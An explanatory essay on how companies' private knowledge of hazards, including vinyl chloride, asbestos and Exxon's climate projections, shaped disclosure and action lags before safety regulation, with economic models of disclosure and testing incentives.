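# How companies' private knowledge of hazards affects when safety regulation arrives

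## What is internal risk knowledge, and how do outsiders learn of it?

Companies often find out that a product is dangerous before any regulator does. The company runs the toxicity tests, takes the complaints, pays the injury claims and employs the plant doctor, while the safety agency may have nothing on file. The timing of a safety rule therefore depends partly on when and how outsiders get the company's evidence. Historians and courts have pieced together how this happened with asbestos, vinyl chloride, cigarettes, cars, several drugs and PFAS, a family of persistent industrial chemicals. The same gap now exists with advanced AI models, because the companies that train them test them before outsiders can use them.

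Internal risk knowledge is a firm's evidence of a hazard before that evidence becomes public. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2019), the US regulator of household products, lists the usual forms for ordinary goods: test reports, customer complaints, quality control data, injury reports, lawsuits and claims, scientific studies, and expert opinions.

"Knowledge" of a hazard can mean very different things. Suppose a company makes an industrial solvent. It first suspects a problem when the plant doctor notices odd liver readings in three workers. It then has a single test result when its own rat study finds liver tumors, and replicated evidence if a second laboratory finds the same tumors. Management may not accept the evidence until later, when executives write down that the solvent causes cancer and start to plan around that fact. These stages can be years apart, and people who argue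 about what a firm "knew" often mean different ones.

US law requires companies to report evidence of a hazard even if management has not accepted that the hazard is real. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once it has information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk. EPA first proposed including information that "may suggest" a risk, but dropped the phrase from its final 1978 policy statement after commenters questioned its authority to require so much. It stressed that reasonable support requires less than conclusive proof and typically comes earlier. Under EPA's 2003 guidance, even a single instance of cancer or birth defects counts if the evidence strongly implicates one chemical or a few. The Consumer Product Safety Commission uses the same "reasonably supports" wording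 and wants firms to report before anyone is seriously hurt.

### Two lags

The disclosure lag is the time from a firm's first solid evidence of a hazard to the day a regulator has that evidence. The action lag is the time from that day to a binding safety rule. For the solvent company, the dates might run like this:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2001 | The plant doctor notes odd liver readings in three workers |
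| 2003 | The company's rat study finds liver tumors |
| 2005 | A second laboratory repeats the result |
| 2008 | Executives accept in a memo that the solvent causes cancer |
| 2012 | EPA receives both studies |
| 2019 | A binding exposure limit takes effect |

Counting from the rat study, the disclosure lag is nine years and the action lag is seven. The disclosure lag falls to seven years if we count from 2005, when the evidence had been replicated, and to four if we count from the executives' memo, as a defender of the company might. The reporting-law threshold is probably the most defensible starting point, because it depends on what the information supported, not on whether anyone senior had accepted it. The rat study meets that threshold, but the doctor's note does not.

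Even with a prompt report in 2003, the exposure limit might not have come in 2010. The EPA's *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request*, a 2026 account of how the chemical reporting duty works, notes that receiving a report does not necessarily trigger immediate regulatory action. Officials with one rat study might well have waited for the second, which would have lengthened the action lag and offset some of the time saved by earlier disclosure.

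The disclosure lag ends when the regulator has the evidence, which can be long before the public does. Reports to EPA under the chemicals law can mostly be released, since health and safety data get little protection as business secrets. For drug trials, however, the historian Lentacker (2021) writes in *The Opioid Documents* that the Food and Drug Administration collects enormous files on each new medicine and then defers to companies' claims that the trial data are confidential.

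### How knowledge leaves a firm

There are six main routes:

- Duty to report: a law obliges the firm to tell a public authority about a hazard or incident within a set time, which for most chemical risks EPA puts at 30 calendar days.
- Inspection or subpoena: officials visit the site, or issue a legally binding demand for documents or testimony.
- Voluntary disclosure: the firm publishes or hands over evidence that no law required it to release.
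- Whistleblower or leak: an insider takes the evidence to an authority, a journalist or the public.
- Discovery: someone sues the firm, which must then hand over relevant documents and have its people answer questions under oath.
- Independent rediscovery: outside doctors or scientists find the hazard for themselves, without having seen the firm's evidence.

One way for outsiders to learn what a company knows often leads to another. Lentacker recounts how Martin Teicher, a psychiatrist at Harvard, reported in 1990 that several patients had developed intense suicidal thoughts within days of starting the antidepressant Prozac. Patients' groups formed across the United States and lawsuits followed, first against the manufacturer, Eli Lilly, and then against the makers of similar drugs. The companies answered that in their clinical trials suicidal acts and thoughts had been no more common on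 the drugs than on placebo. Litigants could check that claim against the companies' own files because the lawsuits gave them access, which outside doctors did not have.

The duty to report is also connected to whistleblowing, since EPA's 2003 guidance applies it to individual employees as well as to the firm. A company can relieve employees of this duty by setting up an internal reporting procedure, but it must then tell them in writing whether their report went to the agency. If the report was not sent, the company must also remind them that the law protects their right to send it themselves.

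### Discovery, protective orders and privilege

Much of the historical evidence came out through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit, normally before trial, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. In US federal courts, discovery is governed by Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* reproduces. A party may ask for anything relevant to a claim or defense, even if a court would not admit it as evidence, as long as the material is not privileged and the effort is proportionate to the case. Proportionality depends on the stakes, the sums involved, the burden of the search, and how much of the information only one side can get. That last factor tends to help an injured worker who is suing the company that holds all the tests.

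Each side must also hand over some documents at the start without being asked, but only those it may use to support its own case. A memo that hurts the company generally comes out only if the other side makes a request broad enough to cover it. With few exceptions, none of this can begin until somebody has sued and the two sides have met to plan the process.

A protective order is a court order that keeps material handed over in discovery confidential. A judge can grant one for "good cause", and may use it to shield trade secrets or confidential research. The plaintiffs' lawyers can then read the documents but cannot pass them on. When Lentacker wrote about the thousands of US lawsuits over opioid painkillers, most of the internal records that the companies had surrendered were confidential under such orders. According to Lentacker, companies typically insist on getting their records back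 as a condition of settling, and keeping evidence out of public view is often one of their main reasons for avoiding trial. Lentacker had campaigned for the release of the opioid papers, so this account comes from one side of the dispute. The disclosure lag can therefore continue even after plaintiffs' lawyers obtain evidence such as the rat study, because the regulator still does not have it.

Privilege lets a firm withhold confidential communications with its lawyers. The leading case on how it works inside companies is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), which concerned bribery, not safety. In January 1976 accountants found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug manufacturer, had paid foreign officials to win business. Upjohn's chief lawyer sent a confidential questionnaire to managers abroad and interviewed them and other staff. In March the company voluntarily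 reported some of the payments to the securities regulator and gave the tax authorities a copy of the report. In November the tax authorities demanded the questionnaires and interview notes.

Upjohn refused to hand over what employees had written to its lawyers, and the Supreme Court sided with the company. The appeals court had wanted to limit privilege to the senior people who act on legal advice, because it feared that a broader privilege would create a "zone of silence" over corporate affairs. The justices thought this limit would defeat the purpose of privilege, because middle-level and junior employees often have the information that lawyers need. They answered the concern about silence by explaining that privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts. The government could therefore still question the employees themselves, and it had already interviewed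 about 25 of them.

So the solvent company could not hide its rat study by mailing it to a lawyer, though it could withhold the covering letter. Lawyers' notes of what witnesses told them, however, are very hard to obtain. Except in unusual circumstances, Rule 26 also bars a party from questioning an expert whom the other side hired for the lawsuit but does not plan to call as a witness, even about facts. A study that lawyers commission when they expect a suit is therefore much harder to obtain than one the company's toxicologists ran ten years earlier. A party that withholds a document must at least describe it well enough for the other side to contest the claim that it is protected.

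### Where the archives come from

The main public archive of papers of this kind is the Industry Documents Library at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The university set it up in 2002 to hold the millions of documents that tobacco companies had disclosed in the lawsuits of the 1990s. It later added papers from the drug, chemical, food, fossil fuel and opioid industries, and more than 1,000 publications have cited its holdings. Kate Tasker's *UCSF Industry Documents Library 2025 Year in Review* puts the total at over 26 million documents. More than 6 million of those are in the opioid archive that UCSF runs with Johns Hopkins University, so many of the papers Lentacker worried about have become public after all.

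The UCSF Industry Documents Library concentrates on documents that became public through litigation, according to its *Collection Development Policy* (2024). These come from court orders, state attorneys general, plaintiffs' lawyers and their expert witnesses, and the federal courts' electronic filing system. Some settlements require the company to make its records public. The e-cigarette maker Juul Labs accepted such terms in 2023, and more than two million of its documents became public as a result. Smaller batches come from freedom-of-information requests, other archives, and journalists and academics who have finished with their files. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that investigates the processed food and agrichemical industries, has donated more than 200,000 pages.

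### What the archives leave out

A case usually enters these collections because someone sued, and the size of each collection reflects how the suit ended. In December 2023 the library held over 15 million tobacco documents, about 13,000 from the chemical industry and about 5,700 from its drug archive. The thousandfold difference between tobacco and chemicals therefore doesn't measure how much executives in each industry wrote about hazards. The library's stated scope is also limited to documents that illustrate industry's efforts to influence health policy and regulation, so its holdings are useful for studying misconduct but a poor guide to how common it is.

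Hindsight distorts how people read the warnings that did get into the files. Someone who opens the solvent file today goes straight to the doctor's note of 2001 because they know what happened later. In 2001, the company might have had forty such notes about forty chemicals, thirty-nine of which came to nothing. Even warnings above the legal threshold are common, and EPA expects around 550 substantial-risk submissions a year from about 35 companies. Judging fairly how a memo looked at the time would require seeing the company's other warnings from that period, but a lawsuit over one product gives people little reason to ask for them.

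The claim that "the company knew" can be legally true when only one toxicologist knew. EPA treats a business as having obtained information as soon as any officer or employee "capable of appreciating the significance" of it has done so. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Imputed knowledge* (2011) rule is much the same, but it also deems a firm to know whatever it would have learned had it taken due care, which may be something no one at the firm knew. These rules are sensible for enforcement, since otherwise a firm could protect itself by keeping bad news from its directors. They are misleading as history, because they don't distinguish a toxicologist whose report went no further than a colleague from a board that read the report and voted to carry on. These are different failures and probably need different remedies.

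The last gap is the hazards that companies reported on time. Between January 1977 and mid-December 2025, EPA received 25,222 initial substantial-risk notices, nearly twice the number of documents in the UCSF chemical collection at the end of 2023. Not all of them were prompt, because the total includes reports that companies turned over in a 1990s audit program meant to bring them into compliance. But many firms told EPA that they had responded to the findings by warning workers and customers, changing labels or processes, or stopping production. Such cases rarely lead to lawsuits or historical research, so lags measured from the famous cases tend to overstate how long companies usually withhold evidence. There is also a bias in the other direction that nobody can measure, because the hazards with the longest disclosure lags may not have come to light yet.

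## Where was the time lost between private knowledge and regulation?

Late safety rules have two main explanations. The first is that regulators would have acted sooner if companies had told them what they knew, so most of the delay is disclosure lag. The second is that officials knew enough but lacked the legal power, the proof that courts demand or the political support to act, so most of the delay is action lag. A duty to report can help an agency that is short of evidence, but it does much less for one that already has evidence it cannot use.

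Missing information explains a good part of the delay in regulating vinyl chloride as a carcinogen, but much less of the delay in regulating asbestos and fossil fuels.

### Vinyl chloride

Manufacturers make PVC plastic from vinyl chloride gas. Until 1974, US plants could legally expose workers to 500 parts per million (ppm), although industry toxicologists had long doubted that this level was safe. In May 1959, V. K. Rowe of Dow Chemical wrote to another manufacturer, B. F. Goodrich, that 500 ppm would cause "appreciable injury" to full-time workers, according to *Vinyl chloride* by Soffritti, Sass and colleagues. Dow published its animal results in 1961 and recommended a limit of 50 ppm, so knowledge of the liver damage stayed private for only about two years.

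The action lag was 13 years, partly because for most of that time no federal agency had general power over workplace air. The limits came from a volunteer body of hygienists, which proposed 50 ppm for vinyl chloride in 1965 but postponed the change after 50 companies objected. When the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) opened in 1971, it adopted the hygienists' 1968 list, which still set the limit at 500 ppm.

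The companies were more secretive about a painful bone disease. In 1964 John Creech, a doctor at Goodrich's plant in Louisville, Kentucky, found four cases among workers. Goodrich's medical director asked a doctor at another plant to look for more "as quietly as possible". Manufacturers in Europe and the United States discussed the disease privately. Goodrich's researchers published 31 cases in 1967. Creech later testified that a draft had named vinyl chloride as the cause but that the published article did not.

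Research on the bone disease then led to evidence of cancer. The Belgian manufacturer Solvay asked an Italian doctor, P. L. Viola, to study the disease in rats, which developed tumors. Viola reported this publicly in 1970, but the rats had breathed 30,000 ppm of vinyl chloride, sixty times the workplace limit, and he cautioned against drawing conclusions about people. Four European companies helped pay for larger experiments by Cesare Maltoni in Bologna, who found liver and kidney cancers at 250 ppm, half the limit. On November 14, 1972, the Europeans described these results to their US counterparts in Washington under a signed secrecy agreement. A guest from the British company ICI refused to start until everyone had cleared the note paper from the tables.

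Two and a half months later, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which researches workplace hazards for the government, published a request for information on vinyl chloride. Maltoni presented early results at a symposium in Bologna in April 1973, but regulators do not seem to have noticed.

Accounts differ on what the companies told NIOSH when they met its staff on July 17, 1973. Soffritti and colleagues write that the companies mentioned Viola's tumors but not Maltoni's. Retired Supreme Court justice Tom Clark (1975), in *Society of the Plastics Industry, Inc. v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration*, wrote that they kept the European discovery from NIOSH until that day, which implies that they revealed it then. The industry's confidential notes of the meeting, which Best (1973) sent to the sponsoring companies in *Vinyl Chloride Research Program*,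 resolve most of the conflict. David Duffield of ICI told NIOSH that the European study had produced "some tumors" but was unfinished and had led to no firm conclusions. When a NIOSH scientist asked about doses, Duffield gave 250 ppm as the lowest level at which tumors had appeared, but the notes do not mention the liver.

That fits what NIOSH's director told the Senate a year later. In *NIOSH Testimony by M. M. Key, August 21, 1974*, Key (1974) said that the institute had heard about the European studies but not that the animals had developed liver cancers. So the companies disclosed the dose but not where the cancers occurred. The omission mattered because one of the cancers in Maltoni's rats was angiosarcoma of the liver, which only 20 to 30 Americans develop each year. Three workers from the Louisville plant had already died of it by the time of the meeting, and officials who knew to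 look for liver cancer might have found those deaths.

Another Louisville worker died in December 1973. Creech recognized the pattern, and Goodrich reported it to NIOSH on January 22, 1974. Officials inspected the plant within two days, and Maltoni presented the rat results at a public hearing in February. On April 5 OSHA issued an emergency limit of 50 ppm, and in early October it set a permanent limit of 1 ppm.

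The disclosure lag for cancer was 14 months, from the Washington meeting to Goodrich's report. The action lag was about ten weeks to the emergency limit and a little over eight months to the permanent one. Disclosure became much faster once the deaths were public. On April 9 a laboratory told the US trade association that mice had developed the same liver cancer at 50 ppm, and regulators had the data by April 15.

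Full disclosure in November 1972 might have brought the emergency limit forward by less than 14 months, so that figure is probably an upper bound on the delay caused by secrecy. OSHA's *Standard for Exposure to Vinyl Chloride* (1974) based the limit on workers' deaths as well as on the evidence from rats. NIOSH's staff had also shown little urgency in July 1973 when they heard of tumors at 250 ppm. They told the companies that vinyl chloride was due for review about halfway through the fiscal year, and asked for progress reports.

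OSHA could move fast in 1974 because it had emergency powers and unusually clear proof, with the same rare tumor appearing in rats and workers. The courts also supported it when manufacturers argued that nobody had shown 1 ppm to be necessary or achievable. Clark held that the government had to protect workers even where the research was incomplete. The industry had forecast costs of up to $90 billion and two million lost jobs, but compliance cost $278 million, by a later estimate that Soffritti and colleagues cite. In a 1980 benzene case, the Supreme Court began to require quantitative evidence of a significant risk, and the vinyl chloride standard would probably have taken longer under that test.

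### Asbestos

Asbestos executives also wanted silence about asbestosis, the lung scarring that asbestos dust causes, but government doctors already knew about the disease. On October 1, 1935, Sumner Simpson, president of the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to Vandiver Brown, a lawyer at Johns-Manville, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". The letter appears in *Five Decades of Deceit*, a law firm's collection of company correspondence. In it, Simpson acknowledged that British trade magazines had run articles on asbestosis. He was pleased that the American trade magazine had not reprinted them.

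A lawsuit in the 1970s brought the letters out of Raybestos-Manhattan's files, about four decades after Simpson wrote them. According to a November 1978 news report republished by Common Dreams (2024), a judge found that the letters showed a conscious effort to play down the hazard to employees and the public for fear of lawsuits. The letters are strong evidence about the companies' motives but weaker evidence that regulators lacked information, because the hazard had been public knowledge for years.

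*Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, recounts that a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported the harm from asbestos in 1898. A British government survey published in 1930 found asbestosis in 66% of workers with 20 or more years in the trade. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* (Lemen and Landrigan, 2017) notes that the *Journal of the American Medical Association* ran an editorial on the disease in 1928. In 1938 the US Public Health Service published a study of asbestos workers and proposed a guidance limit for dust. For asbestosis, then, there was no meaningful disclosure lag. Officials had the evidence by 1938 at the latest, but the first federal limit for workplaces in general came 33 years later.

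Several states adopted the guidance limit, and the federal government later applied it to its contractors. But the limit was weak because only 12% of the workers in the 1938 study had been in the industry for more than ten years, and much of the disease takes longer than that to appear. Gee and Greenberg describe how this problem recurred whenever factories improved their dust controls. Researchers had to wait another 20 years or more to learn whether the new conditions caused cancer, and in the meantime the industry could point to the improvements.

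Company secrecy probably caused more delay over cancer. Scientists had been reporting lung cancer in asbestos workers since the 1930s, and by about 1949 the industry had two unpublished reports of excess respiratory cancers in mice. When the epidemiologist Richard Doll found ten times the expected lung cancer risk among long-serving workers at the British manufacturer Turner Brothers, its directors tried to suppress the result, but he published it in 1955. In the United States, the physician Irving Selikoff could not get company records, so he used a trade union's records of insulation workers. Of 392 workers with at least 20 years' exposure, 339 had asbestosis, and lung cancer was seven times as common as normal. Selikoff published in 1964. Access to company files might have produced such a study earlier, but nobody can say by how many years.

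OSHA set its first asbestos limit in 1971, within months of opening, tightened it by emergency order that December, and issued a permanent standard in 1972. The action lag from Selikoff's study was thus seven years, and OSHA did not exist for nearly all of that time.

A ban took far longer. EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989 under the Toxic Substances Control Act, but the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals threw out most of the rule in 1991, ruling that EPA had not shown a ban to be the least burdensome way to control the risk. EPA then gave up trying to ban chemicals under that law, as Rothschild (2024) recounts. Congress removed the least-burdensome test in 2016, and in 2020 EPA concluded that the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still in commercial use, posed unreasonable risks. It banned those uses in March 2024, 60 years after Selikoff's study.

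That ban remains in force. EPA announced in 2025 that it would reconsider the rule but dropped the plan in July of that year (Gelman, 2026, *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*). Chemical companies' associations had challenged the ban as too strict, while a union and health groups had challenged it as too narrow. The Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges on November 19, 2026, because none of the challengers had properly shown that the rule harmed them or their members (Engelhardt, 2026, *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*). The court did not decide whether the ban was lawful, and another of its panels had struck down a similar EPA rule earlier that year.

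The dates of the ban overstate how long Americans went without protection. Lemen and Landrigan report that US asbestos consumption fell from over 700,000 tons a year in the 1960s and 1970s to 343 tons of imports in 2015. They credit the decline to workplace limits, bans on particular uses, and lawsuits.

The British dates mislead in the opposite direction, because an action lag that ends with a binding rule can look short even when the rule protects few people. Parliament's factory rules on asbestos dust arrived in 1931, a year after the government survey. But they covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and inspectors had brought just two prosecutions under them by 1968.

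### Exxon's warming projections

Exxon, now ExxonMobil, began its own research on climate change in the late 1970s. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) checked the accuracy of the company scientists' global temperature projections. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers and found projections dating from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists had modeled many of these themselves and taken others from outside research.

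The study compared the projections with the temperatures that followed, first by warming over time and then by warming relative to the change in greenhouse gases and other influences on climate. The second method is fairer to a scientist who got the physics right but guessed wrong about future emissions. Depending on the method, 63% to 83% of the projections were consistent with what happened. The average projected warming was 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04°C.

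Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score, on which 100% means a perfect forecast and 0% means a forecast no better than assuming that temperatures would stay the same. Exxon's projections averaged 72%. The projections NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

These figures show that Exxon had good science, but they rely on decades of later measurements. A manager reading a projection in 1982 could not have known that it would prove accurate. In reply, an ExxonMobil spokesman said that people who claim "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions, and pointed to a 2019 New York ruling in the company's favor. That case was about whether Exxon had misled investors over how it accounted for the future costs of climate regulation, so it does not settle what its scientists knew. The company has also long maintained that its understanding developed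 alongside that of other scientists.

The study partly supports the company on that last point, because it found that Exxon's projections matched those of independent academic and government scientists. Several of Exxon's projections had appeared in scientific journals. Advisers to President Johnson had warned about carbon dioxide in 1965. In 1979 a National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5°C to 4.5°C, and EPA published a report on the coming warming in 1983. Exxon's internal papers did not become widely known until journalists obtained them in 2015, 38 years after the earliest projection. But regulators had equivalent evidence almost from the start, so secrecy about the projections cannot explain most of the delay.

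EPA set its first greenhouse gas limits for cars in 2010, an action lag of 27 years from its 1983 report. Some of that time was lost to a dispute over EPA's authority. In 2003 EPA said the Clean Air Act did not let it regulate greenhouse gases for their effect on the climate, and the Supreme Court rejected that view in 2007. Political support was also weak. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that spared developing countries from new commitments or would seriously harm the US economy. The legal basis for regulation has since weakened again. Law360's *Top Enviro Policy Developments From The First Half Of 2026* (2026) lists the repeal of a key rule underlying federal climate regulation.

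In a 2017 study, Supran and Oreskes found that about 80% of Exxon's internal documents acknowledged human-caused climate change, while 81% of its newspaper advertorials on the subject expressed doubt. If those advertorials made voters and politicians less willing to act, Exxon delayed regulation even though regulators already had enough evidence. The size of that effect is very hard to measure.

### Missing information or missing authority?

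| Hazard | Disclosure lag | Action lag |
|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride: liver damage | About 2 years (1959 to 1961) | 13 years (to 1974) |
| Vinyl chloride: cancer | 14 months (November 1972 to January 1974) | 10 weeks to the emergency limit, 8 months to the permanent one |
| Asbestos: lung scarring | Little or none | 33 years (1938 to 1971) |
| Asbestos: cancer | Unclear | 7 years to a workplace limit (1964 to 1971), 60 years to the 2024 ban |
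| Fossil fuels: warming | Little or none | 27 years (1983 to 2010) |

Vinyl chloride and cancer is the only case in which the disclosure lag was clearly longer than the lag that followed it. Elsewhere, most of the measurable delay came after officials could have known about the hazard, and a large part of it came before any agency had the power to act. Other cases fit this pattern, including PFAS after 2000 and the Food and Drug Administration's attempt to regulate tobacco, which the Supreme Court rejected because the agency lacked authority.

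The two explanations can both apply in the same case, because the amount of evidence an agency needs depends on its legal powers. In 1974 OSHA could act on rat studies and a handful of deaths, whereas after 1991 EPA had to compare a ban with every less burdensome alternative. When the law requires that much proof, evidence in company files is more valuable to the regulator, and withholding it does more damage. Selikoff's difficulty in getting records first limited the information available and later made the required proof harder to supply.

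The two volumes of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001 and 2013) offer a wider sample of 34 case studies, including the histories by Soffritti and colleagues and by Gee and Greenberg. In some, a company hid what it knew. In Minamata, Japan, a company doctor fed factory waste to a cat in 1959 and reproduced the disease that was crippling local people. The company kept the result secret, and the government did not officially blame the factory's mercury until 1968. In other cases, no company had the evidence first. The British government's own veterinary scientists identified mad cow disease in 1986, ten years before ministers acknowledged that it had probably infected people.

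The 2001 volume ends with twelve lessons, mostly about how governments should look for warnings and respond to them. None is specifically about forcing companies to disclose. The 2013 volume discusses company secrecy more. Soffritti and colleagues argue that countries which replace injury lawsuits with no-fault compensation will need another way to obtain company records, because the vinyl chloride papers became public through lawsuits.

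The case studies in both volumes cover hazards that people now regard as real, so they cannot show how often early warnings are wrong. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner try to address this in the 2013 report's chapter on false alarms. They reviewed 88 cases in which critics had alleged that governments regulated a nonexistent risk, and judged only four to be false alarms: the 1976 US swine flu vaccination campaign, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a fungal disease of corn. Most of the others were real risks, unresolved questions, alarms that had never led to regulation, or trade-offs between one risk and another.

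Four out of 88 is a useful check on the critics' lists, but it doesn't measure how often early warnings are wrong, because most warnings inside companies never reach a regulator or a critic and so could not appear among the 88. The harm from a false alarm also depends on when officials discover the mistake. A misleading rat study sent to an agency mainly wastes some staff time. But in 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and some of them developed a paralyzing nerve disorder. So it is reasonable to require companies to report possible hazards on weaker evidence than an agency would need for a ban.

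## Why do firms withhold what they know, or avoid finding out?

A duty to report early evidence of a hazard works only if firms have evidence to report. But firms choose which tests to run, and a firm that would have to report a bad result may decide not to run the test. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, starting from an argument that firms should not be able to hide bad news at all.

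### Why silence should give a firm away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that a box can hold up to 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six", buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven and charged more. If the box has no label, they conclude that it is empty. Sellers therefore do best by stating the true number. Economists call this process unraveling. Paul Milgrom published a similar result in the same year.

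The argument did not hold for vinyl chloride. When the manufacturers kept quiet about Maltoni's rat experiment, their customers had no reason to draw any conclusion from the silence, because they did not know that anyone had run the experiment. If the argument held for hazards, a company that said nothing about whether its solvent causes cancer would have to sell it at the price of one that does, and a law against lying would work as well without a duty to disclose.

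Dye (1985) addressed this gap in the argument in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, which considers managers who withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. Investors cannot be sure that a silent manager has a forecast, so they do not assume the worst. Similarly, buyers who cannot tell whether a firm has tested its product will treat silence as only mildly bad news. Firms with bad results can then stay silent and pass for firms that have no results.

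### What a duty to disclose does to testing

Suppose a product is worth 100 to buyers if it is safe and 60 if it is dangerous, and the two are equally likely. Buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth, so an untested one sells for 80. If the law makes the firm disclose every result, a test leads to a price of 100 half the time and 60 the other half. The average is 80, the same as without a test, so the firm will not pay for one.

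If the firm can instead keep quiet, and buyers take silence to mean that nobody has tested, it can announce a good result and sell for 100, or hide a bad one and sell for 80, the price of an untested product. Firms that test sell for 90 on average, so they test whenever it costs less than 10.

Buyers should now be suspicious of silence, since some silent firms are hiding a danger. Suppose testing is cheap for half the firms and very expensive for the rest, so only half test. Out of 100 firms, 50 have not tested, 25 have found their product safe and announced it, and 25 have found a danger and kept quiet. The 75 silent firms' products are worth 73.33 on average, so that is what buyers pay for them. This suspicion makes testing more attractive, because silent firms now get a lower price while firms that announce a safe product still get 100.

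| Rule and buyers' beliefs | Price without a test | Average price with a test | Gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms must disclose results | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Silence allowed, buyers read it as "untested" | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| Silence allowed, buyers know that half of firms test | 73.33 | 86.67 | 13.33 |
| Silence allowed, buyers know that all firms test | 60 | 80 | 20 |

In the last row, buyers assume the worst of any silent firm, and Grossman's result holds again. Buyers' beliefs can also be self-fulfilling. If a test costs every firm 15, no firm will test while buyers take silence to mean "untested", but every firm will test once buyers take it as bad news, so either belief turns out to be correct.

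In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) prove that a test is always worth more to a firm that may withhold the result, even when the danger and the cost of testing vary from firm to firm. In their fuller model, a firm that must disclose still gets some value from testing because it can adjust its price to what it learns. They also explain that honest firms cannot escape suspicion by proving they never tested, because a private auditor cannot reliably confirm that a company is ignorant, whereas the state can take testimony under oath and issue subpoenas.

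### Is the lost testing worth having?

Testing is useful to society when it can stop a dangerous product from being made. In the example so far, every product sells whatever the test finds, so testing changes the price but prevents no harm. Suppose instead that the product costs 70 to make. A dangerous one, worth 60, is then not worth making, and a test that stops it saves 10. The product is dangerous half the time, so the test is worth 5 to society on average. Under a duty to disclose, the test is also worth 5 to the firm. The firm earns 10 if it doesn't test. If it tests, it earns 30 on a safe product and drops a dangerous one, for an average of 15.

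When the firm is allowed to keep quiet and buyers take silence to mean "untested", it gains 10 from a test, twice what the test could be worth to anyone else. The test does no good, because the firm goes on selling the dangerous product. This fits the main conclusion of *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) that voluntary disclosure leads to too much information-gathering and that sellers should have to disclose. A fall in testing therefore does not prove that a disclosure law is bad, since firms may have run some of the lost tests only because they could hide the results.

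Polinsky and Shavell are less favorable to mandatory disclosure. In their model, some buyers value the product more than others, so the firm cannot capture the whole benefit of better information. If the demand curve is a straight line, a test under mandatory disclosure is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society, so firms test too little. Letting firms withhold their results makes testing more valuable to them and can leave society better off. Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better, but they could not find a simple condition for telling which.

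In Polinsky and Shavell's model, voluntary disclosure has an advantage only because it leads more firms to test, so more of them discover that their products are safe and more people buy those products. Firms still hide bad results, so the extra testing does not shorten the disclosure lag. The model also covers only harm to buyers, who can pay less for a product they distrust. The people who developed cancer from vinyl chloride in Louisville were workers, and PVC customers would not have paid less because workers were being harmed.

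Firms often have a hunch before they test, which makes a duty to disclose more likely to deter testing. In the simple example without production costs, suppose the plant doctor's liver readings lead the company to put the chance of danger at 80%. Under a duty to disclose, the company would receive 68 on average if it tested and 80 if it didn't, so it would refuse even a free test. A company that put the chance of safety at 80% would average 92 with a test and would be willing to pay for one. The duty therefore most discourages testing by firms that suspect danger, whose tests matter most. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* likewise finds that mandatory disclosure no longer produces the ideal outcome when sellers start out better informed than buyers.

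If the law requires testing as well as disclosure, a firm can no longer choose to stay ignorant. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would clearly be right if governments could regulate testing perfectly, but regulators do not know enough to specify every useful test. For example, US rules required bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Mattress manufacturers had to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke was toxic.

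### How liability can reward ignorance

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product does, however careful the firm was. In theory, this should remove the incentive to hide hazards or avoid testing for them. Suppose a product costs 70 to make and has an even chance of being dangerous, in which case it does 40 of harm. Buyers who expect full compensation will pay 100 whatever they know about the danger, so the firm gains nothing by hiding it. Without a test, the firm earns 10 on average, after average damages of 20. With a test, it can sell a safe product for a profit of 30 and drop a dangerous one, which raises the average to 15. The gain of 5 equals the test's value to society.

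Under a negligence rule, by contrast, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Firms that meet the standard pay nothing and buyers bear the losses, so Polinsky and Shavell's results are the same as with no liability.

The result for strict liability assumes that victims can prove what injured them. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, Wagner (1997) argues that victims of slow-acting poisons usually cannot, because courts require scientific evidence that the product can cause the disease, and the manufacturer is often the only party able to produce it. Wagner calls the effect "immunity for ignorance" and criticizes an earlier Shavell model for assuming that plaintiffs have other sources of that evidence.

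Changing one assumption in the example shows how strong this incentive could be. Suppose the harm of 40 falls on people who live near the plant, and they can prove their case only if the firm has run a test whose results they can obtain through discovery. An untested product now earns 30, since buyers pay 100 and nobody wins damages. If a test found danger, the product would be unprofitable and the firm would drop it. With a test, the firm earns 15 on average, so even a free test would halve its profit.

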